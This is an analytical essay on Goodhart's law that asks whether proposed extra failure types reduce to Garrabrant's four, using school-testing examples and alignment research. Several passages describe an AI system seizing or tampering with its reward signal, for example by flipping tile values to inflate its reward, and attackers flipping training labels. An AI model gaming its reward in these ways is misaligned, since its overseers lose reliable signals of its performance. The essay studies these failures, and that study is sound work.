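# Do proposed extra types of Goodhart failure reduce to the original four?

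## The four types of Goodhart failure and five proposed additions

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people use it to guide decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist, who wrote a paper on the United Kingdom's monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference volume in 1976. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart meant real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions operating when the data were collected, not spurious correlations. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, repeat his wording unchanged almost half a century later. The version most people quote,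 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase.

Neither wording gives a mechanism. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out four mechanisms in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and narrowed the definition of a Goodhart effect to cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The relationship must therefore already exist, and optimization must be what breaks it. If a thermometer stops tracking the temperature because somebody dropped it, that is not a Goodhart effect. They concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart was discussing,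 since he never set out his law formally.

In their simple set-up, a system has a set of possible states. The goal, V, assigns each state a number for how good it really is, and the proxy, U, assigns each a number that somebody can observe. The regulator, whoever does the optimizing, cannot act on V directly, so it picks a threshold and keeps only the states whose U is above that threshold. The regulator optimizes harder by raising the threshold.

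School tests serve as a running example. An education ministry wants pupils to learn (V), but it measures each school's average test score (U). In ordinary years, scores and learning correlate fairly well. Then the ministry begins to reward, copy and coach schools based on their scores.

### Selecting for the proxy

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest type. Selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the simple model, U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is noise.

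Let V and X be independent standard normal variables, and suppose a state has U = V + X = 4. V and X are interchangeable, so given only the total, they have the same expected value. The two expected values must add up to 4, so the expected value of V is 2. For any score u, it is u/2. If the ministry finds a school four units above the average, it should attribute half of that to luck, such as an easy paper, a good year group or correct guesses.

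The ministry is not wrong to prefer that school, because expected V keeps rising with U. Garrabrant advises taking the largest U when this is the only type of Goodhart failure present. But the correlation between U and V is weaker at high values of U. It is about 0.71 across all states in this model and about 0.27 among states with U of at least 4. (These figures follow from the model; Garrabrant does not give them.) Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, because any inexact metric will diverge from its goal in the tail.

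A Bayes estimate, which pulls the observed score back toward typical values of V, is a partial remedy. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) recommend it in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on. In the model above, the estimate is half the score, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking of schools. In other cases the ranking changes too. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, V is normal with variance 1, and U is V plus or minus 10 with equal probability. A U of 9 then almost certainly means that V is −1 and the error is +10, while a U of −8 almost certainly means that V is 2 and the error is −10. Maximizing U therefore selects the option that scores 9, even though the Bayes estimate of V is higher for the option that scores −8. Demski and Garrabrant add that such estimates are very often intractable, and that they deserve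 trust only if the prior already allows for the way the world really is.

The harmlessness of further selection also depends on the shape of the noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the formula "proxy equals goal plus discrepancy" and found a weak effect with normal noise and a strong one with heavier tails, that is, when enormous errors are less rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, gave the possible outcomes formal definitions, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes how they line up:

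- If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, selection stays useful (benign Goodhart).
- As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier, the correlation among top scorers shrinks toward zero and optimization becomes useless (weak Goodhart).
- At the far end that correlation turns negative, and expected V falls as the threshold rises (strong Goodhart).

In the all-normal model, the correlation shrinks toward zero but expected V keeps rising, so "useless" is too strong a word. The strong case, with heavy-tailed noise, matters more because the same formula can then do active harm, even though Garrabrant described regressional Goodhart as "by far the most benign" of the four types.

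Extremal Goodhart occurs because states in which U takes an extreme value may be unlike the ordinary states in which we observed the relationship between U and V. In Garrabrant's model, U and V are correlated normal variables, restricted to the disc U² + V² < n. If we draw k points at random and keep the one with the highest U, increasing k raises both U and V while k is modest. But as k grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the edge of the disc at U = √n, where V = 0 (the post mistakenly gives U = n).

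For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a disc of radius 5 (illustrative numbers, not Garrabrant's), expected V is 1.6 at U = 2, peaks at about 2.7 near U = 3.7, drops to about 0.9 at U = 4.9 and reaches 0 at the edge. A light search would not reveal the problem, because finding a point beyond U = 4.9 takes tens of trillions of draws. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that the proxy may look sound at every level of optimization anyone has tried, and then fail with little warning.

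The disc also separates the two types, because removing it eliminates the extremal failure but not the regressional one. Garrabrant's basketball version, where height is a proxy for skill, has an example of each. The regressional example is that a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who is 6'3". The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who grew so tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, the ministry's school with the highest score in the country may have got there by dropping every subject that the test leaves out, which no school in the original data had done.

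The usual remedy for extremal failure is to optimize less hard. A quantilizer, for instance, starts from a distribution of options that someone trusts on average, keeps only the top fraction f by proxy value, and picks at random from those. If the average error over the trusted options is at most e, the proxy overestimates the pick by at most e/f in expectation, because in the worst case all of the error is in the top fraction. With e = 0.01 and f = 1%, that bound is 1.

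### Acting on the proxy

So far the ministry has only chosen among existing schools. This is selection, which means picking existing states by their proxy value without changing how those states arise. Intervention means acting on a variable so that its value no longer depends on its usual causes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the two because an intervention changes the space of states itself, which allows a kind of error that selection cannot produce.

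Causal Goodhart is the mistake of trying to increase the goal V by raising the proxy U in a way that doesn't affect V. U and V are correlated if V causes U, or if a third thing causes both, but in neither case does raising U directly increase V. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. The ministry makes a similar mistake when it pays for lessons in exam technique, which raise scores without improving students' knowledge of history.

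Garrabrant gives a test for telling causal failure from the other three types. Only causal failure goes away when one samples a world that already has a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the value. Someone who picks days when the street is full of umbrellas will mostly get rainy days. Likewise, if the ministry looks for schools that already score well before any coaching, it will tend to find schools where pupils know more, though noise in the scores will cause some errors. Garrabrant therefore recommends sampling where possible and, where an intervention is unavoidable, first checking that the proxy causes the goal.

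A failure is causal Goodhart if it results from the regulator's intervention. A mistaken view of cause and effect is neither necessary nor sufficient. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a regulator with a perfectly correct model can still break the relationship by acting. In their example, a developer uses wind-speed data to site windmills and builds so many in one area that the windmills slow the wind. A regulator who gets the causal diagram wrong but only selects runs into worse regressional or extremal effects, not causal ones. Manheim and Garrabrant work through several such mistakes, including overlooking a common cause of U and V, or a step between them that adds its own noise.

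### When somebody else exploits the proxy

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal, W. V and W draw on the same resources, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. If the agent knows that the regulator optimizes U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W, and high U then stops coinciding with high V. Garrabrant's example is aspiring professional basketball players who lie about their height. In the schools example, a head teacher whose bonus depends on the average score may suggest that the weakest pupils stay at home on test day. Garrabrant regards adversarial Goodhart as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and Demski and Garrabrant say it is the type people most often have in mind.

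Hennessy and Goodhart work out a case of this kind with explicit costs. A statistician fits a prediction rule to historical data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes the rule. Later applicants can alter their inputs, at a cost, to raise their own predicted outcomes. Suppose the rule has one input with coefficient b, and shifting that input by an amount a costs (c/2)a². The applicant's net gain is ba − (c/2)a², which is largest when a = b/c. That shift raises the prediction by b²/c without changing the true outcome. With b = 1 and c = 2, each applicant shifts the input by 0.5, which raises the prediction by 0.5 and costs 0.25.

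In this version every applicant faces the same cost, so all the predictions rise by the same amount and their order stays the same. The statistician can cancel the bias by lowering the rule's intercept. Applicants still bear the cost of manipulating their inputs, even though they gain nothing, because anyone who abstained would fall behind. If the cost depends on the percentage by which an applicant alters an input, the statistician has to lower the slopes instead.

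Garrabrant offers less as a general remedy. Keeping the proxy secret may work against ordinary adversaries, but he doubts it would work against superintelligent ones. His other idea is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have little room to attach anything to the winning option. He says this is not a good plan.

Demski and Garrabrant also roughly order the types by how much optimization power it takes before they appear, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Correcting for the noise in a proxy therefore addresses only the regressional type, and the other three can still appear under stronger optimization.

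### The sub-cases in the 2018 paper

Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide every type except the regressional.

| Sub-case | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Model insufficiency | Extremal | The regulator learned a simplified relationship, such as a straight line, and selection leads to states where the missing terms matter. |
| Change in regime | Extremal | V follows U by one rule up to some value of U and by a different rule above it. |
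| Shared cause intervention | Causal | The regulator pushes a common cause of U and V to its maximum, and only their separate errors still vary. |
| Intermediary intervention | Causal | The regulator fixes a variable on the path between V and U, and U stops responding to V. |
| Metric manipulation | Causal | The regulator sets U directly and touches nothing else. |
| Campbell's law | Adversarial | An agent who knows the regulator's proxy picks a metric of its own that benefits from the regulator's selection. |
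| Normal cobra effect | Adversarial | The regulator rewards an agent for U, and the agent finds an extra cause of U to push. |
| Non-causal cobra effect | Adversarial | The regulator rewards an agent for U, and the agent's own selection brings on extremal failure or worsens the regressional kind. |

The cobras come from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which British authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Judging by the table, the adversarial sub-cases involve the same mechanisms as the other three types. The agent selects or intervenes, and a regressional, extremal or causal failure follows.

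Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate shared cause intervention with two correlated tests and a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, one of the traits that lead to good marks on both. Once every pupil has that skill, it no longer explains differences in their marks, and the correlation between the two tests falls. Pupils need not be worse off, but their scores become a poorer guide to any further decision.

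Campbell's law is named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who argued that the more people use an indicator for decisions, the more it attracts corruption. The paper's model of it is the least obvious of the set. The regulator's proxy is its goal plus a disturbance X, and the agent's metric is W multiplied by X. If X is independent of W and averages zero, the agent's metric has no correlation with W over the full range of states. (The paper allows X any mean, but the correlation vanishes only when the mean is zero.) The regulator then selects for high U, which favours states where X is large and positive. Among those states the agent's metric and W rise together, so the regulator's selection alone makes the metric useful to the agent.

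### Five candidates for the list

Garrabrant's original post proposes "(at least) four" mechanisms, leaving room for more. The same phrase appears in his article with Manheim, in *New paper* (2018), MIRI's announcement of that article, and in *Embedded Agency*. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant discuss a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal. They can see how this might be classed as extremal or causal Goodhart, but they leave open whether it is one of the four types "or a fifth". *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the original post, objects that the scheme omits several kinds of Goodhart failure, many of them best described in terms of a principal and an agent.

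The rest of the discussion concerns five proposed types, each of which can occur in the ministry's tests. The school cases are illustrations and do not come from the sources above.

- *Tampering* raises the proxy by altering how someone measures, records or computes it. A teacher rubs out wrong answers and fills in right ones before the answer sheets go off for marking.
- *Performativity* occurs when publishing or using a measure changes the population that the measure describes. The ministry prints a ranking of schools, ambitious families move their children to the schools at the top, and next year's scores describe a different set of pupils.
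- *Drift* is a change over time in what a metric refers to, or in the goal itself. The exam board replaces algebra with statistics over ten years, and a mark of 70 comes to stand for different knowledge under the same name.
- An *invalid proxy* did not track the goal even before anyone optimized it. The test turns out to reward familiarity with the layout of the paper, and its scores never had anything to do with learning.
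- *Aggregation* combines several metrics into one number, which people then optimize. The ministry adds test scores, attendance and graduation rates into a composite league table, and schools work on whichever component is cheapest to raise.

Drift and invalid proxies differ from a sound measure that becomes unreliable because people optimize for it, though they are easy to confuse with it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes such a measure on leaderboards for AI systems that explain their own outputs. Researchers check a score on some existing systems and find that it tracks the quality of the explanations. Developers then build new systems mainly to do well on the score. The systems in the original check no longer represent the ones now competing, so nobody can be sure that the score still tracks quality. Here optimization causes the problem, as Manheim and Garrabrant's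 definition requires. An exam drifts because the board revises it, whether or not any school is chasing marks, and if a test never measured learning, optimizing for its scores can't be what made it invalid.

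## The case that the four types already cover the additions

Garrabrant's 2017 post used sugar as an example of extremal Goodhart. People evolved to like sugar when it was scarce and a sign of nutrition, and now they seek out so much of it that it harms their health. A reader objected in the comments that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data is a different mistake from Goodhart's. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between training data and environment is a Goodhart failure. He counted the sugar case because people optimized for sugar, and the resulting abundance took them outside the conditions in which the proxy had worked.

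The scope condition requires that the optimization itself cause the proxy to fail. Suppose an education ministry sets the same exam in two regions and ties money to the scores in only one. If scores track learning only in the region where no money is at stake, the optimization caused the failure. If scores never tracked learning in either region, the exam was an invalid proxy. If scores become less related to learning at the same rate in both, the exam has drifted. (This illustration is not Garrabrant's.) The comparison can mislead if optimization in one region affects the other, for instance if the exam board responds to coaching in one region by rewriting the exam for both.

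Ruling out invalid proxies and unprompted drift in this way is weaker than reducing them to one of the four types. An exam that never measured learning is no longer a counterexample to the list, but that doesn't make it a case of regressional Goodhart, and it is still useless to the ministry.

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a similar filter. He left out systems that pick up unacceptable behaviour from biased training data and systems not designed to be fair, calling these "more basic failures of system design". He was less decisive about feedback loops in which a system predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents, police patrol those areas more heavily and find more crime, and the system then trains on what they found. He wrote that such loops may involve overoptimization "only indirectly",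 yet he classed a related loop, in systems that train by playing against themselves, as model insufficiency, a sub-case of extremal Goodhart. So the scope condition clearly excludes failures in which optimization plays no part, but is harder to apply when a system's own outputs feed back into its data.

### New failures inside the old types

The remaining candidates are failures that optimization does cause. A defender of the four types can point out that such failures have fit within the list before. When Manheim and Garrabrant expanded the original post, they described many new ways for a proxy to fail but didn't add a fifth type.

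They show how this works with a regulator who overlooks one of the causes of the proxy. The regulator believes that U depends on V and some noise, but another factor, X, also affects it. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the failure by how X behaves:

- If X looks just like the noise that the regulator already assumed, the result is a worse case of regressional Goodhart.
- If X has a different distribution from that noise, the regulator's model is insufficient, which is extremal Goodhart.
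- If X has a nonlinear effect, the failure is a change in regime, which is also extremal.

In the all-normal model, for example, the ministry expects V to be half of any score. Now suppose that families also buy private coaching, which adds a third independent normal variable, also with variance 1. Expected V is then a third of the score. For a school that scores 6, the ministry forecasts 3 when it should forecast 2. If instead a handful of schools had enormous amounts of coaching and the rest had none, the ministry's model would fail mainly among the top scorers, where it does its selecting. (The coaching example is an illustration.)

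Manheim and Garrabrant also anticipated some of the proposed additions in their 2018 paper. Their example of metric manipulation, a causal sub-case, is a teacher who changes test scores or grades, which is very close to tampering. They count this as causal only if the teacher is the regulator, and they place a teacher who works for somebody else under adversarial Goodhart. They address aggregation in a footnote, where they write that using several metrics "follows similar dynamics" to using one, though they don't demonstrate this.

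The four types are defined broadly, which makes it easier to fit the proposed additions under them. Almost any failure that results from someone's action counts as causal if the regulator acted and as adversarial if another agent did. For the same reason, the fact that the list has never needed a fifth type is fairly weak evidence that the four types identify the right mechanisms.

### Manheim's multi-party failures

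Manheim's 2019 paper is a better test, because he set out to add failures that the earlier work had not covered. He describes five kinds of multi-agent failure, which he defines as cases where an agent that could have done well behaves in a way that harms its own outcome because of what other agents do.

| Failure | What happens | One of Manheim's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. | Fishing fleets in different regions each catch the fish they can see, and their total catch makes the whole population collapse. |
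| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. | Scientists put so much effort into competing for grants that they have less left for research. |
| Adversarial misalignment | An opponent seeks out the cases that the victim's model handles badly. | A chess engine chooses the openings that its opponent plays worst. |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent gives the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. | Somebody floods a rating system with false reviews. |
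| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses it to change the victim's actions. | An attacker flips some of the labels in a model's training data. |

Manheim does not treat these five as new mechanisms. In a later comment, he said a key point of the paper was that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or failed coordination. By single-agent modes he meant regressional Goodhart, the two extremal sub-cases and causal Goodhart. He leaves out adversarial Goodhart, which he treats as a matter of how agents interact. The paper refers to the "completeness" of this single-agent scheme but does not argue for it.

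Accidental steering fits his claim well. Suppose a fish population collapses once the total catch exceeds 10 units, and four fleets take 3 units each. No fleet could cause the collapse alone, but together they take 12. For each fleet, catching more fish had always paid off, and beyond the threshold it no longer does. That is a change in regime, and the only new element is that four agents crossed the threshold together. (The numbers are illustrative, but Manheim's model has the same form.)

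Coordination failure is harder to reduce. In Manheim's model, agents bid for a shared resource and receive it in proportion to their bids. If two research groups with 10 units of money each both bid 1, each gets half of the resource and has 9 units left for research. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 units left. Both groups are worse off, yet it isn't obvious which proxy has diverged from which goal. A commenter on *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim's post summarizing the paper, raised a similar difficulty about overfishing. The commenter argued that the problem would still arise even if everybody knew exactly what overfishing would do. It would then be caused by conflicting incentives rather than a faulty measure.

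A defender of the four types can use the scope condition here. If no proxy has failed, there is no Goodhart effect to classify, so the case isn't a counterexample to the four types. But it does count against Manheim's stronger claim that every multi-agent failure reduces to a single-agent failure.

In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a September 2018 post that became part of the 2019 paper, Manheim wrote that he intended his five kinds to be exhaustive and not to overlap, but "I'm not sure either is true." He suspected that some failures might need three or more parties, though he couldn't find any. The paper makes a stronger claim, calling the list "conceptually complete", but with several limits. One is that the list leaves out cases in which agents coordinate to manipulate a system. Those cases are covered by a later taxonomy, announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's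 *New Report*, that sorts multi-agent risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

The five kinds probably also overlap. The same commenter thought that input spoofing and goal co-option looked like special cases of adversarial misalignment. In the post, Manheim put the Campbell's law example from his work with Garrabrant under goal co-option, but in the paper he moved it to adversarial misalignment. This overlap doesn't refute the claim that the failures reduce to single-agent ones, since the kinds could overlap and still include nothing new.

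### Turning a changing proxy into a fixed one

Goal co-option also conflicts with Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions of the goal and the proxy as fixed functions that assign one number to each state, because an attacker who rewrites a reward function changes the proxy itself. Drift seems to break the same assumption. When an exam board replaces algebra with statistics, pupils with the same knowledge as before get different marks.

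A defender can reply that the description of the state included too little. None of the authors above makes this reply, but researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, often use the same technique.

Let s be the state in the ordinary sense, such as what a school's pupils know. Let c be the condition that the measure or the goal depends on, such as the exam year, the published rule or the setting of an instrument. U_c(s) and V_c(s) are the values of the proxy and the goal in state s under condition c. Now define an enlarged state and two new functions:

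s′ = (s, c)

U′(s′) = U_c(s)

V′(s′) = V_c(s)

Each enlarged state has exactly one value of U′ and one value of V′, so both functions are fixed. Suppose a school would score 80 on the old exam, which tests algebra, and 50 on the new one, which tests statistics. In the original description, the school has two values of U. In the enlarged description, (school, old exam) and (school, new exam) are separate states and U′ gives each of them one mark, so the change in the proxy becomes a move from one state to another.

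The four definitions now apply to s′ as they did to s. Selecting for high U′ also selects for the gap between U′ and V′, which is regressional Goodhart. If all the past data come from one range of conditions, and the highest values of U′ lie outside that range, selection leads to extremal Goodhart. The failure is causal if the regulator changes c and that breaks the relationship, and adversarial if another agent changes c for its own ends.

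Combined with the scope condition, this gives the most general argument for reduction. If optimization did not bring about the change in c, the failure is not a Goodhart effect. If it did, then either the regulator or another agent selected the new condition or acted to produce it, and in each case one of the four definitions applies.

The construction has precedents. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022) studies a decision process whose rewards and transitions repeat every N steps. Adding the position in the cycle to the state turns it into a process with fixed rules. With a weekly cycle, for instance, a state on day 9 becomes "this state, on day 2 of the week". *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general version as a common method. Each state s at time t becomes (t, s), and the memory required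 grows in proportion to the number of time steps.

Researchers have also treated the reward function as a variable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses one parameter for the reward function the designers intended and another for the one the system has at a given time. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent that earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses a point for each rock. Two tiles control these values, and the agent can switch a value between −1 and +1 by standing on a tile. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal area holds one diamond and three rocks. The intended reward is 1 − 3 = −2, but if the agent switches the value of rocks to +1, the implemented reward is 1 + 3 = 4. If the state includes the tile settings, a single fixed function gives both rewards.

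Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) provide the closest precedent for a changing goal in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose preferences change, partly because of an AI system's actions, as a family of reward functions indexed by the person's cognitive state, θ. They acknowledge that one could add θ to the state, but say that this would not settle which of the person's preferences should count. The definition of V′ above does settle this, by judging each moment by the goal in force at that moment, but without justifying that choice.

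### Three standards for a reduction

Even if the enlarged state always works, it shows only that a definition applies. A claim that a proposed failure "is really" one of the four types can mean at least three things:

- *Fit by definition.* The type's definition is true of the failure.
- *Fit by model.* The type's simple model reproduces the failure. For regressional Goodhart the model is U = V + X with normal noise, and for a change in regime it is a relationship that switches at a threshold.
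- *Fit by remedy.* The measures that work against the type also work against the failure.

These can come apart even in cases that have nothing to do with the proposed additions. Let V be normal with variance 1, and let U be V plus independent noise. In 99 schools out of 100, the noise is also normal with variance 1. In the remaining school, which the ministry can't identify, it has a standard deviation of 10. Selecting for high scores still means selecting for noise, so the definition of regressional Goodhart fits. But expected V is about 1.9 for a school that scores 4, about 0.3 for one that scores 6, and less than 0.1 for one that scores 8, because a score of 8 almost certainly comes from an erratic school. Garrabrant's advice for regressional Goodhart, to take the option with the largest U, would lead the ministry to prefer the 8 to the 4. (The numbers are illustrative. Majka and El-Mhamdi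 credit earlier work, including El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, with the general point that the outcome depends on how heavy the tails of the goal and the discrepancy are relative to each other.)

A defender could reclassify this case as extremal, since the schools the ministry selects for very high scores differ in kind from most of those it observed. Selecting less hard, the remedy for extremal failure, would then help. The case fits both definitions, so they can't settle which type it is, but the two types have opposite remedies.

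Manheim himself has sorted failures by their remedies. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) considers regulators who misunderstand cause and effect. If the mistake only leads to regressional or extremal Goodhart, he finds it no more worrying than those types, because the same solutions apply. These include limiting how hard a system optimizes and letting people correct its metric along the way. He worries more about regulators whose actions change the causal structure, such as those who kill crop-eating birds without realizing that the birds also eat other pests. He argues that telling an AI system to minimize its impact is unlikely to help in such cases, because the system would estimate its impact with the same faulty causal model.

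Whether Manheim's multi-party failures count as new types depends heavily on the standard chosen. Accidental steering meets the definition of extremal Goodhart, and a threshold model reproduces it. But the usual remedy, optimizing less hard, can fail. If each of the four fleets cuts its catch from 3 to 2.6, the total is still 10.4 and the fish population still collapses. Each fleet would have to cut to 2.5, and a fleet that doesn't know how many others there are can't work that out. Manheim writes that quantilizers and similar limits can help prevent an agent from overoptimizing by accident, but don't effectively defend against systemic failures that arise from interaction.

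Testing has the same problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* grants that tests of a single AI agent might, in theory, elicit the same worrying behaviour that appears in a group. But it argues that such tests cannot show how a larger swarm would evolve or what it could do.

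## The case that the four types assume a fixed proxy and a fixed goal

The enlarged state lets defenders of the four types treat a changing proxy as a fixed one, as Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions require. But an opponent can argue from the same requirement that the list may look complete only because its formal set-up cannot express other failures. If so, redescribing a failure to fit the set-up does not remove that limitation.

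### Five assumptions in the 2018 set-up

The set-up rests on five assumptions, and each one, when dropped, makes some kind of failure hard to state. (Manheim and Garrabrant do not list them this way, and the school examples are illustrations.)

- *A given set of states.* Using a proxy can produce states that nobody could have listed in advance, such as a new kind of school that exists only to coach children for the exam. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, point out that a proxy can reflect only a finite set of environments, while the possible future ones are infinite. Manheim and Garrabrant loosen this assumption in a footnote on evolution, where the states selected in one generation produce those of the next.
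- *A goal that gives each state one number.* A proxy can only diverge from a goal if there is a goal. Without this assumption, it is hard to say what goes wrong when people haven't agreed on what they want, or when what they want changes while they pursue it.
- *A proxy that gives each state one number.* If the state is what pupils know, this leaves no room for a clerk who alters the marks or a board that changes the syllabus. It also excludes a regulator who consults several measures and never combines them.
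- *One regulator.* The adversarial type brings in other agents, but only by contrast with a single regulator. In academic publishing, the people who compete for posts also review papers and sit on hiring committees. If they inflate publication counts, the definitions don't settle whether the failure is causal or adversarial.
- *A relationship that existed before optimization.* Suppose the ministry introduces a citizenship test and ties funding to it from the first sitting. There are no scores from a time when nobody was chasing them, so it is hard to tell a test that stopped working from one that never worked. Older data may not help much either. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) makes the related point that indicators, once they are part of how people govern a system, become components of the system they measure.

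Manheim and Garrabrant don't keep to all five throughout. They treat the proxy as a function of the state when they discuss selection, but as a node in a diagram when they discuss causal Goodhart, where the regulator can set its value while leaving everything else alone. A defender of the four types can fairly say that the simple model of the first two types assumes a fixed proxy but the whole scheme doesn't.

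The same defence doesn't work for the goal. In the models of the cobra effect, the regulator changes an agent's goal by adding the proxy to it, but the regulator's own goal never changes. More recent formal work also keeps the goal fixed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* separates the gap between a trained AI system and its training objective from the gap between that objective and the true goal, but it takes the true goal as given.

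### Goals that are still under negotiation

John and colleagues, whose fields include neuroscience, economics and ecology, use "proxy failure" for what others call Goodhart's law. They look for it in systems far removed from government policy, and ask whether it requires a well-defined human regulator with a clear goal. Their counterexamples are academia, education, healthcare and competitive markets, where "the goal may be a dynamically changing social agreement".

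Take their entry for the economy. Companies pursue profit, the market selects among them, and the goal is prosperity or wellbeing. Nobody in the market has to hold that goal. John and colleagues add that a market may behave as if it were maximizing, say, gross domestic product, and that nobody should assume that this matches what the people in it want. Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, define a Goodhart effect in terms of a goal that the optimizer intends. If no optimizer intends the goal, their definition has nothing to apply to. (This last step goes further than John and colleagues, who treat the four types as a useful subdivision of their subject.)

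John and colleagues still find proxy failure in such systems, but only after somebody attributes a goal to them. In their reply to 20 published commentaries, they reject the idea of a single correct goal and say that failure is always relative to the chosen regulator, goal and agent. They give the example of the sweetener aspartame. Sweetness is a proxy for nutritional value, but it stops tracking nutrition in aspartame, which tastes far sweeter than sugar. The proxy fails if the goal is to find energy-rich food, but it works for people who buy aspartame because they want sweetness without the calories.

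One commentator, Pernu, suggested choosing the goal of the larger system, so that a person's goals take priority over those of their dopamine system. John and colleagues agree about addiction but reply that this rule gives the wrong answer in other cases. When companies profit from addictive products, the larger system is the market, and its goal should arguably give way to those of the individuals inside it.

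Even when the goal is clear, regulators seldom leave the proxy alone. John and colleagues describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find an easy way to raise the proxy, the regulator responds by demanding more of it or changing it, and the agents adapt again. In one of their examples, primate pregnancy, the mother's body used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce an imitation of the hormone, then produced more and more of it, and mutations altered its structure so that it stayed in the blood longer.

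The 2018 set-up handles well the case where a regulator demands more of the same proxy, since this only raises the threshold. But a regulator who replaces the proxy has a new function U, with a new Goodhart effect. The four types can classify each round, but none of them describes a cycle in which each fix makes the next failure possible.

The proxy can also replace the goal. Another commentator, Watve, calls this a "predatory proxy", and John and colleagues connect it with the older idea of goal displacement. Suppose that after twenty years of league tables, everyone at the ministry uses "good education" to mean "high scores". U and V are now the same function, so their correlation is 1. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, there is no longer a Goodhart effect, though this may be the outcome that critics of testing feared most.

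### Whether one person has a V

John and colleagues' hardest cases involve many people. Steiner raises a similar doubt about a single person in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts on AI systems that learn human values. He set out to describe AI designs that would escape Goodhart's law, but came to think that this framing was leading him to write nonsense. He denies that humans have a V, Garrabrant's symbol for the true goal.

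Steiner isn't claiming that people value nothing. His claim is that no set of true values sits inside a person waiting for somebody to read it off. Anyone who infers a person's values has to make choices along the way:

- which physical system counts as the person, and in what surroundings
- how to get from that system's behaviour to preferences
- what to do when the person says different things at different times
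- how to extend the preferences to situations the person has never met

Different choices can lead to very different values, and Steiner holds that no set of choices is privileged. He calls the usual version of the law "Absolute Goodhart" because it compares an AI's values with fixed human ones. He wants to replace it with "Relative Goodhart", which would describe the same bad behaviour without relying on a unique standard.

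One reader objected that these are all difficulties in finding a person's values, and that none of them shows the values don't exist. Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against judging an AI by comparing its results with a human's actual utility function. He wrote that the open question was how to talk formally about misalignment without that standard.

The reader's distinction affects whether the four types apply. If a best V exists but nobody can identify it, the definitions still apply but are hard to use. If some of the choices have no right answer, then in some cases there is no V for the proxy to diverge from. Steiner's list strongly supports the first claim, but the second depends on his premise that no method is privileged, which is much easier to dispute.

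### What the enlarged state costs

The enlarged state does answer the complaint about a fixed proxy, as far as definitions go. The trouble starts when somebody tries to use the labels. (None of the authors above makes the argument that follows.)

Suppose the ministry has ten years of scores from a single exam and published no ranking during that time. In the eleventh year it publishes a ranking and rewards the top schools. A teacher alters some answer sheets. Ambitious families move their children to the leading schools. The exam board, under pressure to show progress, drops the hardest topics. In the enlarged description, each of these is a move to states with a high U′ outside the conditions in the data, where the old relationship between scores and learning no longer holds. All three therefore meet the definition of extremal Goodhart.

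The three failures have little else in common. The ministry could deal with the first by sealing the answer sheets, the second by following the same pupils from year to year, and the third by giving a sample of pupils an old paper. The label "extremal" doesn't point to any of these remedies. A defender of the four types can add a second label, but the choice between causal and adversarial depends on who acted. If the teacher, the families and the board all have goals of their own, all three failures are also adversarial, and the labels still don't distinguish them.

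Including the date makes this worse, because dates never repeat. Extremal Goodhart originally excluded failures among ordinary states. Once the date is part of the state, every state from the eleventh year onwards is new. The scope condition still excludes failures that would have happened without optimization, but the extremal label covers almost every failure that optimization causes from then on.

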